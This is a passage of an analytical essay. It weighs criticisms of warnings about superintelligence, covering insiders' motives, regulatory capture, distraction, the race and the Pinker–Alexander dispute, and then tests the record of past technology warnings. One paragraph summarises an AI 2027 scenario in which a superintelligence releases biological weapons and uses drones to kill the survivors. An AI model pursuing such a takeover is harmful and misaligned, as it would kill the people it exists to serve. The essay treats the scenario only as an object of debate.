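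The advertising theory also has a logical problem. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* notes that some people take the insiders' fear as proof of danger, while others take it as a sign that the companies want to slow their own spending. Bremmer's two motives also conflict, since boasting attracts investors and calls for restraint can deter them. If self-interest would explain a boast, a warning or a request to slow down equally well, then none of these statements is evidence that self-interest produced it. Critics need other evidence, such as internal documents or private lobbying against safety rules by a company that warns in public.

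A more careful version concerns regulation. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's story of "Baptists and bootleggers". Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol because they believed drink did harm, and bootleggers supported them because they sold it illegally and wanted no legal competition. Andreessen thinks AI has its Baptists, who fear catastrophe, and its bootleggers, who run large AI companies and would profit from rules that keep out start-ups and open-source developers. In his view, the bootleggers usually get what they want.

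In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, applied this idea to Anthropic. Jack Clark, one of the company's co-founders, had just published an essay called *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. Clark compared people today to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. When the child turns on the light, the shapes are usually clothes on a chair, but Clark thinks that with AI people will find a real creature. Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry bends the rules that govern it to its own advantage. A year later *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant*, a piece in the partisan newsletter The Dossier, accused Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman of trying to build a cartel by loading smaller rivals with costs they couldn't afford.

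This charge is easier to test than the advertising theory, because anyone can read the rules that a company supports. In 2025 Anthropic backed SB 53, a California law whose heaviest duties fall on AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a start-up would have to become very successful before they applied to it. The government licence for the most capable models that Altman proposed to the US Senate in 2023 fits Andreessen's story much better, because an established company can pay for lawyers and inspections more easily than a new one. So the charge is plausible for some rules and weak for others. Even where it is right, it has no bearing on how dangerous superintelligence is.

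A third group of critics thinks that the people who warn are sincere and sees their sincerity as the problem. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, called the concern a secular religion in September 2026. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, accepts that insiders such as Hubinger are sincere and are not producing "marketing hype". But he adds that nearly everyone in AI safety also belongs to the Rationalist community, a movement founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky to help people reason better, and he jokingly compares it to Scientology. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation described forecasts of extinction as "prophecies" because each one relies on assumptions that nobody can test.

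Some of this is mere distaste. The journalist Jesse Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, calls it the "Weirdo Argument". He says that many of the people concerned about AI are odd and some have unconventional love lives, but that this is irrelevant to whether they are right. Singal gives money to effective altruist causes and admits that he may be biased.

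The religious comparison contains a better argument. In a New York Times column that Singal quotes, Cal Newport wrote that apocalyptic talk from AI leaders doesn't mean they have seen evidence hidden from everybody else, because Rationalists have always talked about AI that way. If he is right, a hundred worried insiders may all be repeating an old argument they heard from each other. This could explain much of the agreement inside a few companies. It doesn't explain the surveys of published AI researchers well, because about half of them put the risk at 10 per cent or more, and nobody has suggested that the Rationalist movement is large enough to account for that.

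### When a motive matters

To reject a claim because of where it came from is to commit the genetic fallacy. Suppose a man who sells lifeboats tells a ship's passengers that there are too few on board. He would gain if they believed him, but they can count the boats themselves, and once they have, his motive no longer matters. The premises of the argument about superintelligence are also public, so anyone can examine them without asking who wrote them.

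If the passengers are instead locked in their cabins and have only the salesman's word, his motive matters a great deal. Most people who heard Hubinger's estimate were in this position. They couldn't check his number, and the main reason to take it seriously was that he works at Anthropic and might know something they don't.

Bayes' rule shows how much such a warning should change a listener's mind. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 19. Suppose also that insiders would warn with probability 0.6 if the danger were real and 0.3 if it were not. The warning is twice as likely if the danger is real, so the odds double to 2 to 19, and the probability rises to 2/21, or about 9.5 per cent. The table gives the same calculation for other speakers.

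| Speaker | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it is not | Probability of danger after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would warn in either case | 0.6 | 0.6 | 5% |
| Insider with some reason to exaggerate | 0.6 | 0.3 | 9.5% |
| Disinterested expert | 0.6 | 0.05 | 39% |

Nobody has measured these probabilities, and the ones in the table are only illustrations. The first row shows that a bad motive can make someone's testimony worthless as evidence for a claim without showing that the claim is false.

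By the same rule, if insiders behave as in the second row and nobody warns, the listener's estimate should fall to about 2.9 per cent. Critics who give no weight to the warnings of AI employees would also have to give no weight to their calm if they were all calm.

A sincere believer with no financial motive also belongs in the top row if he joined an AI company already convinced of the danger and would have read almost anything he saw there as confirmation. For the same reason, listeners should be careful about adding up warnings. Warnings from two independent insiders in the second row would raise the estimate to about 17 per cent, but if the second insider is repeating the first, the estimate should stay at 9.5 per cent.

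### People who paid to speak

One way to judge a speaker's motive is to look at what they stood to gain or lose by speaking. Amodei and Clark own part of a company whose value may depend on how powerful people think its models are. Coxon gave up his job, and NDTV reported in September 2026 that he left before his equity vested. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition, but he couldn't have counted on that when he refused.

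These losses make greed a poor explanation, though they don't remove every reward. Big Technology notes that a former employee who speaks out can expect podcast appearances, book deals and offers from lobby groups. A sacrifice also doesn't show that someone is right, since people have given up far more than shares for false beliefs. Kokotajlo's refusal does show that he believed what he was saying, which contradicts the advertising theory but not Karpf, who never doubted it.

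A listener should also ask what the speaker is qualified to speak about, since an AI engineer may know what colleagues think but have no special knowledge of how a virus might spread. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, defended Coxon against false stories about his politics and career, pointing out that he had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. Marcus thinks Coxon's talk of extinction is mostly speculation, but considers him a good witness to what people at those companies think, which was much of what Coxon claimed. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* adds that most insiders who expect extinction know very little about the fields, such as biology, in which they imagine it happening.

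The same tests apply to people who say there is nothing to fear. Newport contrasted the Rationalists with calmer figures such as Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that AI companies use. Singal replies that Huang has more reason than anyone to want people calm. Suppose Huang would offer reassurance with probability 0.95 if AI were safe and 0.9 if it were dangerous. His reassurance should then lower a listener's estimate of the probability that AI is dangerous from 5 per cent to about 4.7. Andreessen and Sacks have invested in technology companies that regulation might slow. O'Connell at least discloses that Anthropic owes him several thousand dollars from a settlement with authors.

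### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

The harm that critics most often attribute to the warnings is that people who worry about extinction stop worrying about what AI is doing now. The Los Angeles Times column mentions job losses and the environmental damage from data centres. Ball quotes Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London and fears that rules built around "a future fantasy" would leave the power of today's companies untouched.

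Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested part of this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms such as bias, or stressed its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then measured how worried participants were about different dangers.

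Reading catastrophic headlines made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is evidence against the claim that attention to extinction drives out attention to present harms. In every experiment, participants worried more about the immediate risks than about the existential ones.

The result is strong evidence against the claim that an ordinary reader has a fixed supply of worry about AI. It is much weaker evidence about institutions, which do have limited time and money. A parliamentary committee that uses its one free afternoon to discuss extinction can't use it to discuss hiring software, and a foundation can give each pound away only once. Reading a few headlines in a survey is also very different from living through a month in which politicians and television presenters talk about little besides extinction.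 Critics like Stilgoe could therefore accept all of Hoes and Gilardi's findings and still be right about what governments will do.

### Whether the warnings sped up the race

Marcus makes a more serious accusation in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. He argues that people who wanted to slow AI down have sped it up. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. He says that by announcing AGI was close, the doomers gave the AI companies free publicity and persuaded the White House that language models were vital to the nation's survival. Money, political support and the race with China followed.

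The history of the companies supports part of this. Three of those now racing to build superintelligence exist partly because people were afraid of it. Sebastian Mallaby, who has written a book about the AI laboratory DeepMind, told Mounk in *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence* that two of DeepMind's founders met at a lecture on safety. Elon Musk and Altman planned OpenAI as a safer rival to DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic left OpenAI because they thought it wasn't safe enough.

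It's harder to say how much slower the race would have been without the warnings. Google, Meta and the Chinese technology companies had commercial reasons to build large models regardless of the warnings. If Altman had never worried about AI, someone else might have released a popular chatbot a year or two later, or perhaps at the same time. Marcus also treats two separate messages as one. The claim that AI will soon be extremely powerful attracts investors and generals, but the claim that nobody knows how to control it ought to put them off. His complaint is strongest against speakers who describe AI's power vividly but say little specific about the lack of control.

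The events of September 2026 are a partial counterexample, because within days of Coxon's post the heads of several leading companies said they supported a slower pace. It is unclear whether they will keep to it. As Marcus would have predicted, Trump immediately rejected the idea because he feared that China would take the lead.

### Violence and emergency powers

In April 2026 Sam Altman's home in San Francisco was attacked. Critics link the attack to warnings about superintelligence. They argue that if the public is told that the people who run AI companies are about to kill everybody, someone will conclude that attacking these people is self-defence, and that those who spread the message share the blame.

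A single attack can't show that warnings lead to violence. That would require knowing what the attacker had read and believed, and whether such attacks become more common when warnings do. But the worry doesn't depend on one case. If one listener in ten million turned violent, an audience of 100 million would produce ten attackers. Whether the warning is true makes little difference to that number, since a correct warning about a poisonous factory could also lead someone to attack its owner.

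A speaker can answer the argument for violence without softening the warning. Burning down one executive's house would not stop his company, let alone its competitors, and would turn the public against anyone who agreed with the attacker. Speakers can also say which lawful steps they want. A person who hears that there is a bill before the Senate has more reason to stay within the law than one who hears that disaster is certain and that no politician will ever act.

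Governments can use force too, which worries a different set of critics. In a 2023 essay in *Time*, Yudkowsky wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike to enforce an agreement on AI. He was calling for action by states, not private violence, but critics can fairly ask who would decide that a data centre was rogue. A government that believes human survival is at stake could justify almost anything, including censorship, surveillance of researchers and a ban on computers above a certain size. The Dossier warns of an international AI authority, modelled on the United Nations, that would take such decisions away from voters.

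The clearest American example so far of a government using its power over AI companies has a different origin. Marcus describes how Amodei refused to let the Pentagon use Anthropic's models for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones without human control. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, turned to OpenAI, which signed a contract that Marcus considers full of loopholes. Marcus suspects that Hegseth pushed so hard partly because people had told him how powerful these systems were. If so, the danger is that a government will believe claims about AI's power while ignoring the warnings.

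The danger of emergency powers is a good reason to write narrow laws with expiry dates and appeals to a court, but it doesn't justify hiding a real threat, just as the abuse of quarantine wouldn't justify hiding an epidemic.

### Pinker and Alexander

The psychologist Steven Pinker, who has complained about doom-laden talk for years, argued in 2018 that it wastes resources and wears people down psychologically. Freitas-Groff (2018), in *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*, agreed that wasted resources would be a pity but thought the objection "begs the question", because money spent on a serious risk is not wasted. The same reply applies to any argument that the warnings do more harm than good. A critic can measure the harm without knowing how large the danger is, but can't tell whether that harm outweighs the benefits.

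On 20 September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, challenged Pinker to a public debate. Alexander puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. He accused Pinker of spreading personal attacks, such as the suggestion that nobody should trust people with unconventional lifestyles. Pinker (2026) refused on 26 September in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He wrote that debates are a spectator sport and that he had criticised ideas rather than people. He stood by his view that most doomer scenarios are "preposterous".

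In the same letter, Pinker admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news summary. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and uncontrolled AI agents seriously, but he thinks doomsday scenarios do nothing to prevent them. In his view, careful safety engineering would help, with independent oversight, accountability and human control. He also finds it ironic that many of the people driving the race come from the community that warned against it, which is close to Marcus's point.

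Much of the disagreement was about intelligence. Pinker holds that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, however philosophers define the word. He reminded Pinker that in 2022 Pinker had doubted that larger models would overcome simple failures, such as adding one trophy to two, which they soon did. Alexander also cited research in which a single factor explained about 80 per cent of the variation in AI models' benchmark scores. He then cited a joke paper that "proves" no machine can be larger than a human because size has many dimensions, even though a cruise ship is larger than a person.

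Alexander has the stronger argument on the narrow question. "More intelligent" is a useful description even if a system's abilities are uneven, and Pinker's forecasts were wrong. But showing that models will become much more capable doesn't settle whether they will have dangerous goals. Pinker is also still partly right, since a brilliant system may still have to wait for the results of slow experiments.

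Their argument about honour is also partly about whether motives and lifestyles matter. Alexander wrote that Pinker's public writing on AI had been "dishonorable". Pinker denies that he attacks people, which fits some of his remarks better than others. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him as saying that the people who worry about AI share a "bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with the Rationalist and effective altruist movements. It is fair to criticise the habit he describes, piling one doubtful assumption on another, but not to criticise people for their membership.

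In a much longer essay on 23 November, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) turned to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander helped to write. In one of its endings, a superintelligence releases biological weapons in major cities in 2030 and uses drones to kill the survivors. Pinker noted that *AI 2027* had named 2027, then about six weeks away, as the single most likely year, though he acknowledged that its median estimates were later. Such a vivid date helps critics, because when it passes without incident, many people will remember it, forget the medians, and be less likely to listen to the next warning.

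Pinker may well be right that the scenario does little for safety engineering. His broader claim, that doomerism is counterproductive, is harder to accept as it stands, because people can be alarmed and still support safety engineering. Alexander also wants better safety research, and many of the people Pinker criticises would welcome his remedies. The two men disagree about whether to slow AI development by international agreement. Slowing down would give up benefits for nothing if good engineering is enough, but if it isn't, Pinker's programme would fail however careful the engineers were. Whether engineering is enough depends on how dangerous superintelligence is, and neither man can settle that by pointing to the effects of the other's rhetoric.

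### How to warn

People who agree about the danger still disagree about the harm that warnings do, which suggests that the two questions are separate. Alexander opposes a strategy he calls SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"), which holds that worried employees should resign and worried companies should stop work, whatever their rivals do. He fears that if an international pause then failed, the companies still building superintelligence would have fewer people who cared about safety. Zvi, in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should normally stop, and that resigning in public "obviously works". Coxon's case supports Zvi on publicity, but it is too early to know what Anthropic lost when Coxon left.

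Tone is also hard to get right. Bremmer wants people to warn about bioweapons and hacking, which everyone can picture, and leave out the apocalypse. But someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 10 per cent would then be hiding his main concern. Prospect's *The sirens of the AI apocalypse* gives a reason to think that calm language can fail too. The philosopher Günther Anders, writing after Hiroshima, argued that people can build things whose effects they can't imagine. He called this the "Promethean gap". People may know that everyone could die yet feel nothing, and a warning mild enough to offend nobody may not change that.

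Hardly any of this bears on whether the warning is true. Even a true warning can cause distraction, feed the race, provoke violence or encourage emergency powers. These risks give a speaker reasons to name a lawful remedy, to be as clear about the lack of control as about the power, and to avoid putting a date on a guess. The interests and loyalties of the people who warn do bear on the truth, but only for listeners who rely on their word. A speaker can help those listeners by disclosing what he stands to gain and by separating what he saw at work from what he has concluded about the future. Listeners could then treat Coxon's report of what his colleagues believe as testimony, and judge his 10 per cent figure by the argument for it.

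## The record of past warnings about technology

The simplest form of the objection from technological progress relies on a count of failed warnings:

1. People have warned of disaster from nearly every important new technology.
2. Nearly all of these warnings were wrong.
3. The warning about superintelligence is of the same kind.
4. It is therefore probably wrong too.

This is a reasonable way to argue if the premises are true. An insurer who knows only a driver's age bases the price on the record of other drivers that age. Someone who can't follow the technical argument about superintelligence could likewise start from how often similar warnings have come true. The third premise depends on what superintelligence would be like, but the first two are claims about history, which anyone can check without knowing about AI.

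### The pattern that critics see

Yann LeCun has compared fears of AI doom to European monarchs' fears about coffee, as the blogger algon33 recalls in *The Doomers Were Right* (2025). The monarchs feared coffeehouses because they thought people plotted revolution there. Charles II of England ordered the coffeehouses closed in December 1675 but gave up less than two weeks later.

*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, by the psychologist Amy Orben (2020), describes the pattern in much more detail. It begins with Mary Preston, an American paediatrician who studied hundreds of children and concluded in 1941 that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. The number of radios Americans owned had grown from 6,000 in 1922 to 44 million by 1940. Hardly anyone worries about radio now, and many parents would be glad if their children listened to a radio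 play instead of using their phones.

Orben finds similar alarm about novels, television and social media, and divides each episode into four stages. The public becomes worried about a new technology. Politicians take up the worry and ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from scratch, because they have no theory from the previous technology. Their results arrive too late to guide policy, and by then a newer technology has set off the next panic.

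Unfamiliarity may explain part of this. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* found that people with personal experience of a new technology are less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. If people become alarmed about whatever is new, they would be alarmed about AI whether or not it was dangerous, so their alarm would be very weak evidence of danger.

Orben's cases only partly support the critics, though. They concern children and the media, and Preston never suggested that radio would end civilisation. Orben complains that research is too slow and repetitive to help governments act where they should, and she doesn't argue that all the worries were groundless.

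In April 2026 Ben Landau-Taylor applied the idea to catastrophes in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, published in Palladium. He lists nuclear war, pollution and the exhaustion of resources, overpopulation, global warming and now AI, and points out that civilisation is still here. He grants that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should judge separately from the trend. He wants to explain why so many people are always convinced that technology is about to destroy them.

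His history is a problem for the first premise. He finds no popular fear of a technological apocalypse during the Industrial Revolution or in the decades after the 1860s, when trains, mass production and electric light changed daily life. The closest was a worry that coal would run out, which did not spread beyond intellectuals. Popular fear of an apocalypse began only after the First World War, when writers predicted that the next war's weapons would destroy civilisation. If he is right, people have predicted catastrophe from only a handful of technologies in about a century, too few to estimate reliably how often such predictions fail.

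Not all of these predictions failed. Some writers of the 1920s and 1930s foresaw the bombing of cities, as Landau-Taylor acknowledges, though civilisation survived it. Warnings about what a nuclear war would do have not been tested, because nobody has fought one.

### What the coffee example can show

In a 2024 essay on what he called the "coffeepocalypse", Scott Alexander looked for a reading of the coffee comparison that would make it a good argument. The comparison fails as a proof, because one mistaken warning can't show that a different warning is mistaken. He likens it to arguing that AI must be a fish because someone once wrongly denied that halibut are fish.

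He looked for a general principle behind the example. One candidate is that most technologies don't go wrong, but people also make the argument using global cooling and overpopulation, which aren't technologies. Another is that prophecies of the end of the world always fail, but the warnings about cooling and overpopulation did not say that everyone would die. Disasters that kill enormous numbers of people, such as the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS, do happen.

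The coffee story might instead be an existence proof, a single case showing that people can be wrong about a danger. Perhaps, then, those who worry about AI should be humbler, but the story refutes only someone who claims to be certain. Someone who expects to lose the lottery has no reason to change their mind on hearing that somebody once won it.

A more generous reading is that the coffee example reminds listeners of many other panics, such as those over marijuana and violent video games, and so of a rule that panics usually come to nothing. But listeners also know of dangers that people took too lightly, including tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin. To use the rule, a critic would have to show that groundless panics are more common than neglected dangers. Alexander thinks nobody has shown this, and perhaps nobody could.

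Finally, the story might be one small piece of evidence among many. Alexander compares it to the claim that Russia will win a war because it has good tanks, which ought to count for something. How much the story counts depends on how the speaker found it. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that 50 per cent or 95 per cent of warnings are false. If someone picks a past warning at random and it proves false, the probability of the 95 per cent figure rises from 50 per cent to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.5), or about 66 per cent. But people who mention coffee have almost always gone looking for a false warning. They would find one whichever figure is right, so the probability should stay at 50 per cent.

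Alexander admits that his own side argues the same way. Stuart Russell likes to tell how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Alexander had found this a helpful warning against being too sure that superintelligence is impossible, but then noticed that it too is a single example that someone had gone looking for. The story is a fair answer to the claim that experts never wrongly call things impossible, but hardly anyone makes that claim.

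One of Alexander's readers suggested a better rule, that most threats don't materialise when the people announcing them stand to gain from being believed. This is more plausible than an argument based on warnings about coffee, but testing it would also require counting how many such threats materialised and how many didn't.

Even if a fair survey favoured the critics by finding that 95 of every 100 warnings were false, it would suggest starting from a 5 per cent chance that the next one is true, which matches AI researchers' median estimate of the risk in a 2023 survey. The warning could therefore be "probably wrong", as the argument concludes, but the risk could still be large enough to act on, for the same reason that people keep oversensitive smoke detectors.

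### Four ways a warning can turn out

A count of past warnings about technology needs to cover how good the reasoning was and what people did in response, as well as whether each warning was right or wrong.

Some warnings were false and badly reasoned. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a study of 12 children that suggested a link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Parents or doctors had remembered the first signs of autism appearing within two weeks of the injection. But children get the vaccine at about the age when parents start to notice autism, so some cases will follow an injection by coincidence. Such a small study, with no comparison group, could not tell coincidence from cause. Large studies found no link. Ten of Wakefield's co-authors withdrew their support in 2004, according to Hansen and Tickner in *The precautionary principle and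 false alarms* (2013), but by then fewer British parents were vaccinating their children.

The fear that an atomic bomb might set fire to the air was also false, but it deserved a careful answer. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an explosion could start nuclear fusion in the atmosphere's nitrogen. Each reaction would release more heat, so the burning might spread around the world. His colleague Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was practically impossible. In a 1946 report, Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin explained that the burning air would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could replace it, so the reaction would die out. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and the experimental data were poor.

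Checking took a few physicists some time, while not checking would have meant risking everyone's life on a guess. They could check because they already had the relevant equations, but nobody has equations that would settle the question about superintelligence.

Other warnings were true, and people acted on them. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could damage the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms, each of which can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed in Montreal to cut CFC production. The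 layer is now slowly recovering.

The last group consists of true warnings that people ignored for a long time. In 1925, after several workers at American plants had died of lead poisoning, the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that lead in petrol would slowly poison the public. An official committee found no good reason to ban leaded petrol. The United States finished removing lead from petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. By then the lead had damaged the brains of several generations of children.

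Tobacco followed a similar course. British and American studies in 1950 found that patients with lung cancer were much more likely than other patients to be heavy smokers. Cigarette companies disputed the link for decades, and consumption per adult in the United States did not peak until 1963. The delay was longer for asbestos. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) dates the first clear and credible warning to 1898, and Britain did not ban the last kind of asbestos until 1999.

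### Why successful warnings look false

When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the warning may have been a false alarm, or people may have heeded it and prevented the harm. Someone who looks back years later and sees only that the disaster never came can easily confuse the two.

A warning that helps prevent a disaster can later be mistaken for a false alarm, as happened with the ozone layer. In 1994, seven years after the Montreal Protocol, three American authors included ozone depletion in a book about exaggerated environmental fears, and Hansen and Tickner found it there when they were collecting alleged false alarms. Correct warnings that are ignored are much harder to mistake for false alarms, because the disasters leave victims. A critic who counts every disaster that didn't happen as a failed prediction will therefore count successful warnings against the people who gave them.

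This argument can be abused, since anyone whose prediction failed can say that the warning worked. We can check that claim by looking for signs of the danger itself. Scientists measured chlorine in the stratosphere and watched the ozone hole grow, for example, so they have good evidence that the danger was real before it receded.

The "millennium bug", or Y2K, is a harder case. Many computer programs stored years as two digits, and engineers feared that the programs would read 2000 as 1900 and fail. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and few serious problems followed. Engineers who had found and fixed real faults say that the repairs worked. Sceptics answer that countries such as Italy and Russia, and many small businesses, did far less and also had few problems. But small businesses often used standard software that the manufacturer had already repaired,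 and countries that started late could copy other people's solutions. Some of the work was clearly necessary, but it is much less clear that all of it was.

### Counting alleged false alarms

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, tried to find out how often governments had regulated dangers that didn't exist. They searched books, articles and websites for cases that someone had described as over-regulation or a false alarm, and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They collected 88 cases, most of them from a few authors who were mainly critics of regulation.

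To count as a real false alarm, a case had to pass two tests. A government must have taken action against a suspected risk, and later evidence must have shown with "high confidence", meaning at least 67 per cent, that the risk did not exist. Hansen and Tickner repeated the results in their 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency, which lists the verdict on each case. Adding up the list gives these totals:

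| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| People raised an alarm but no government acted | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics had overlooked another risk from the same source | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing the risk would create a different one | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
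| The alarm was false | 4 | Saccharin |

The four false alarms were about saccharin, food irradiation, swine flu and southern corn leaf blight, a disease of maize. Only the first two concerned a technology. Saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats, so in 1977 the United States required a warning label, but scientists later concluded that it doesn't have this effect in people. The swine flu alarm was the most serious mistake. After an outbreak among soldiers in New Jersey in 1976, President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole American population, but the epidemic never came. About 40 million people received the vaccine, and by mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. The disease was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among the rest, so the government suspended the programme. Hansen and Tickner still doubt that the decision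 to vaccinate was wrong on the evidence available at the time.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that Hansen and colleagues had called risks real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. He complained, for instance, that they treated regulators' cautious assumptions as measurements and treated disputed statistical links as proven causes. Some of their verdicts do seem too ready to find a real risk, such as the one on the flavouring monosodium glutamate, which many food scientists would dispute. But his objection would only move most of the doubtful cases into the unsettled group, without showing that they were false alarms, and it hardly affects cases such as the ozone layer or second-hand smoke and lung cancer.

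The definition also excludes many warnings that were false in the ordinary sense. The measles vaccine scare was false, but it doesn't count because no government withdrew the vaccine. If all 11 unregulated alarms and all 32 unsettled cases were false, the total would rise from 4 to 47, or 53 per cent of the list. The true total could be far above 4, but it is below 47 because the unregulated group includes the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.

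A larger problem is that Hansen and colleagues examined warnings that someone had already called false. Their result is good evidence that critics often call a real or undecided danger a false alarm, but it doesn't show what share of all warnings come true. Hansen and Tickner also point out that governments tend to wait for strong evidence before they regulate, which would keep the number of mistaken regulations low even if most warnings were false. Their conclusion that fear of false alarms is "misplaced" is therefore stronger than their evidence supports.

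The cases of ignored warnings are no more representative. The European Environment Agency chose the 14 hazards in its 2001 volume largely because people had ignored warnings about them. The editors asked industry for examples of unnecessary precaution but received none they thought suitable. A second volume, in 2013, added more neglected dangers, including leaded petrol, though according to PreventionWeb five of its stories show the benefits of a quick response. Neither the agency nor its critics have run a fair test, which would mean collecting every warning from, say, 1970 before looking at the outcomes, and then finding out what happened to each.

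### Ehrlich's famines and Simon's bet

The critics have some very strong individual cases, and the best known is that of the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who died in March 2026. His 1968 book *The Population Bomb* began, "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. He also forecast that deaths would reduce the world's population to about 1.5 billion by 1985, according to The Free Press' *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong—but He Still Changed the World*.

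Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026) reports that, contrary to Ehrlich's warnings, the yearly death rate fell from 12 to 8 per 1,000 people as the population grew from 3.5 billion in 1968 to 8.3 billion. In developing countries, the share of people without enough to eat fell from 37 per cent around 1970 to 8.2 per cent in 2024.

Ehrlich can't claim that his warning prevented the famines he predicted, because he had written that they would come "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". The improved wheat that did so much to feed Asia was already spreading when his book appeared in 1968. Down To Earth's *Paul Ehrlich, often called alarmist for dire warnings about human harms* defends him on the grounds that he overstated a danger that seemed plausible at the time and that other respected scientists had also warned about.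 That is a fair defence of worrying about famine, but not of claiming that it was certain.

His case also shows how much damage a mistaken warning can do if people act on it. Ehrlich wanted compulsory population control if voluntary methods failed. He proposed that the United States should press India to sterilise men with several children, and should send helicopters and surgical instruments to help. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, attacks an admiring obituary in a leading scientific journal for omitting this proposal. India's government did sterilise millions of people in the mid-1970s, many of them under pressure, though many others besides Ehrlich had called for population control.

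In 1980 the economist Julian Simon challenged Ehrlich to a bet on whether raw materials would become scarcer. Ehrlich chose five metals, and they put $200 on each. Simon would pay Ehrlich the increase if the prices, adjusted for inflation, rose over ten years, and Ehrlich would pay Simon the decrease if they fell. All five prices fell. Copper, for example, became about 24 per cent cheaper, so Ehrlich owed $48 for it. In October 1990 he posted Simon a cheque for the total, $576.07.

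Simon was partly lucky. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) repeated the bet for each metal and each decade since 1900 and found that the two men would have won about equally often. Three economists at the College of the Holy Cross found that Ehrlich would have won 61.6 per cent of the 99 ten-year periods between 1900 and 2008. The result also depends on how the metals are priced. Human Progress' *Luck or Insight* priced them by how long people had to work to buy them and found that Simon would have won 54.2 per cent of the time.

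The choice of metals mattered less. Kirchner calculates in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* that Simon would also have won in the 1980s with a basket of 42 commodities. Prices kept falling in the 1990s, then rose sharply after 2000 as China built factories and cities.

Ten years is too short to test Ehrlich's or Simon's view, since a recession or a war can move prices for reasons unrelated to scarcity. Over the long run, the evidence favours Simon. Our World in Data found that the five metals cost roughly what they did in 1900, although the world now produces about 40 times as much copper each year and 250 times as much nickel. Donella Meadows, an environmental scientist, described an argument that Ehrlich had bet on the wrong thing, because prices barely reflect physical scarcity until a resource has almost run out. That may excuse his loss of a ten-year bet, but it is a weaker reply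 to a century in which production grew enormously and prices ended roughly where they began.

Ehrlich was a respected scientist with a detailed argument, and he was wrong about the famines, so expertise and a plausible mechanism are not enough to make a warning reliable. His mistake was to underestimate what people would invent. People who worry about superintelligence cannot be making quite the same mistake, since they expect inventors to succeed in building it, but they could still underestimate how quickly people will invent ways to keep it safe.

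### Losses that people accepted

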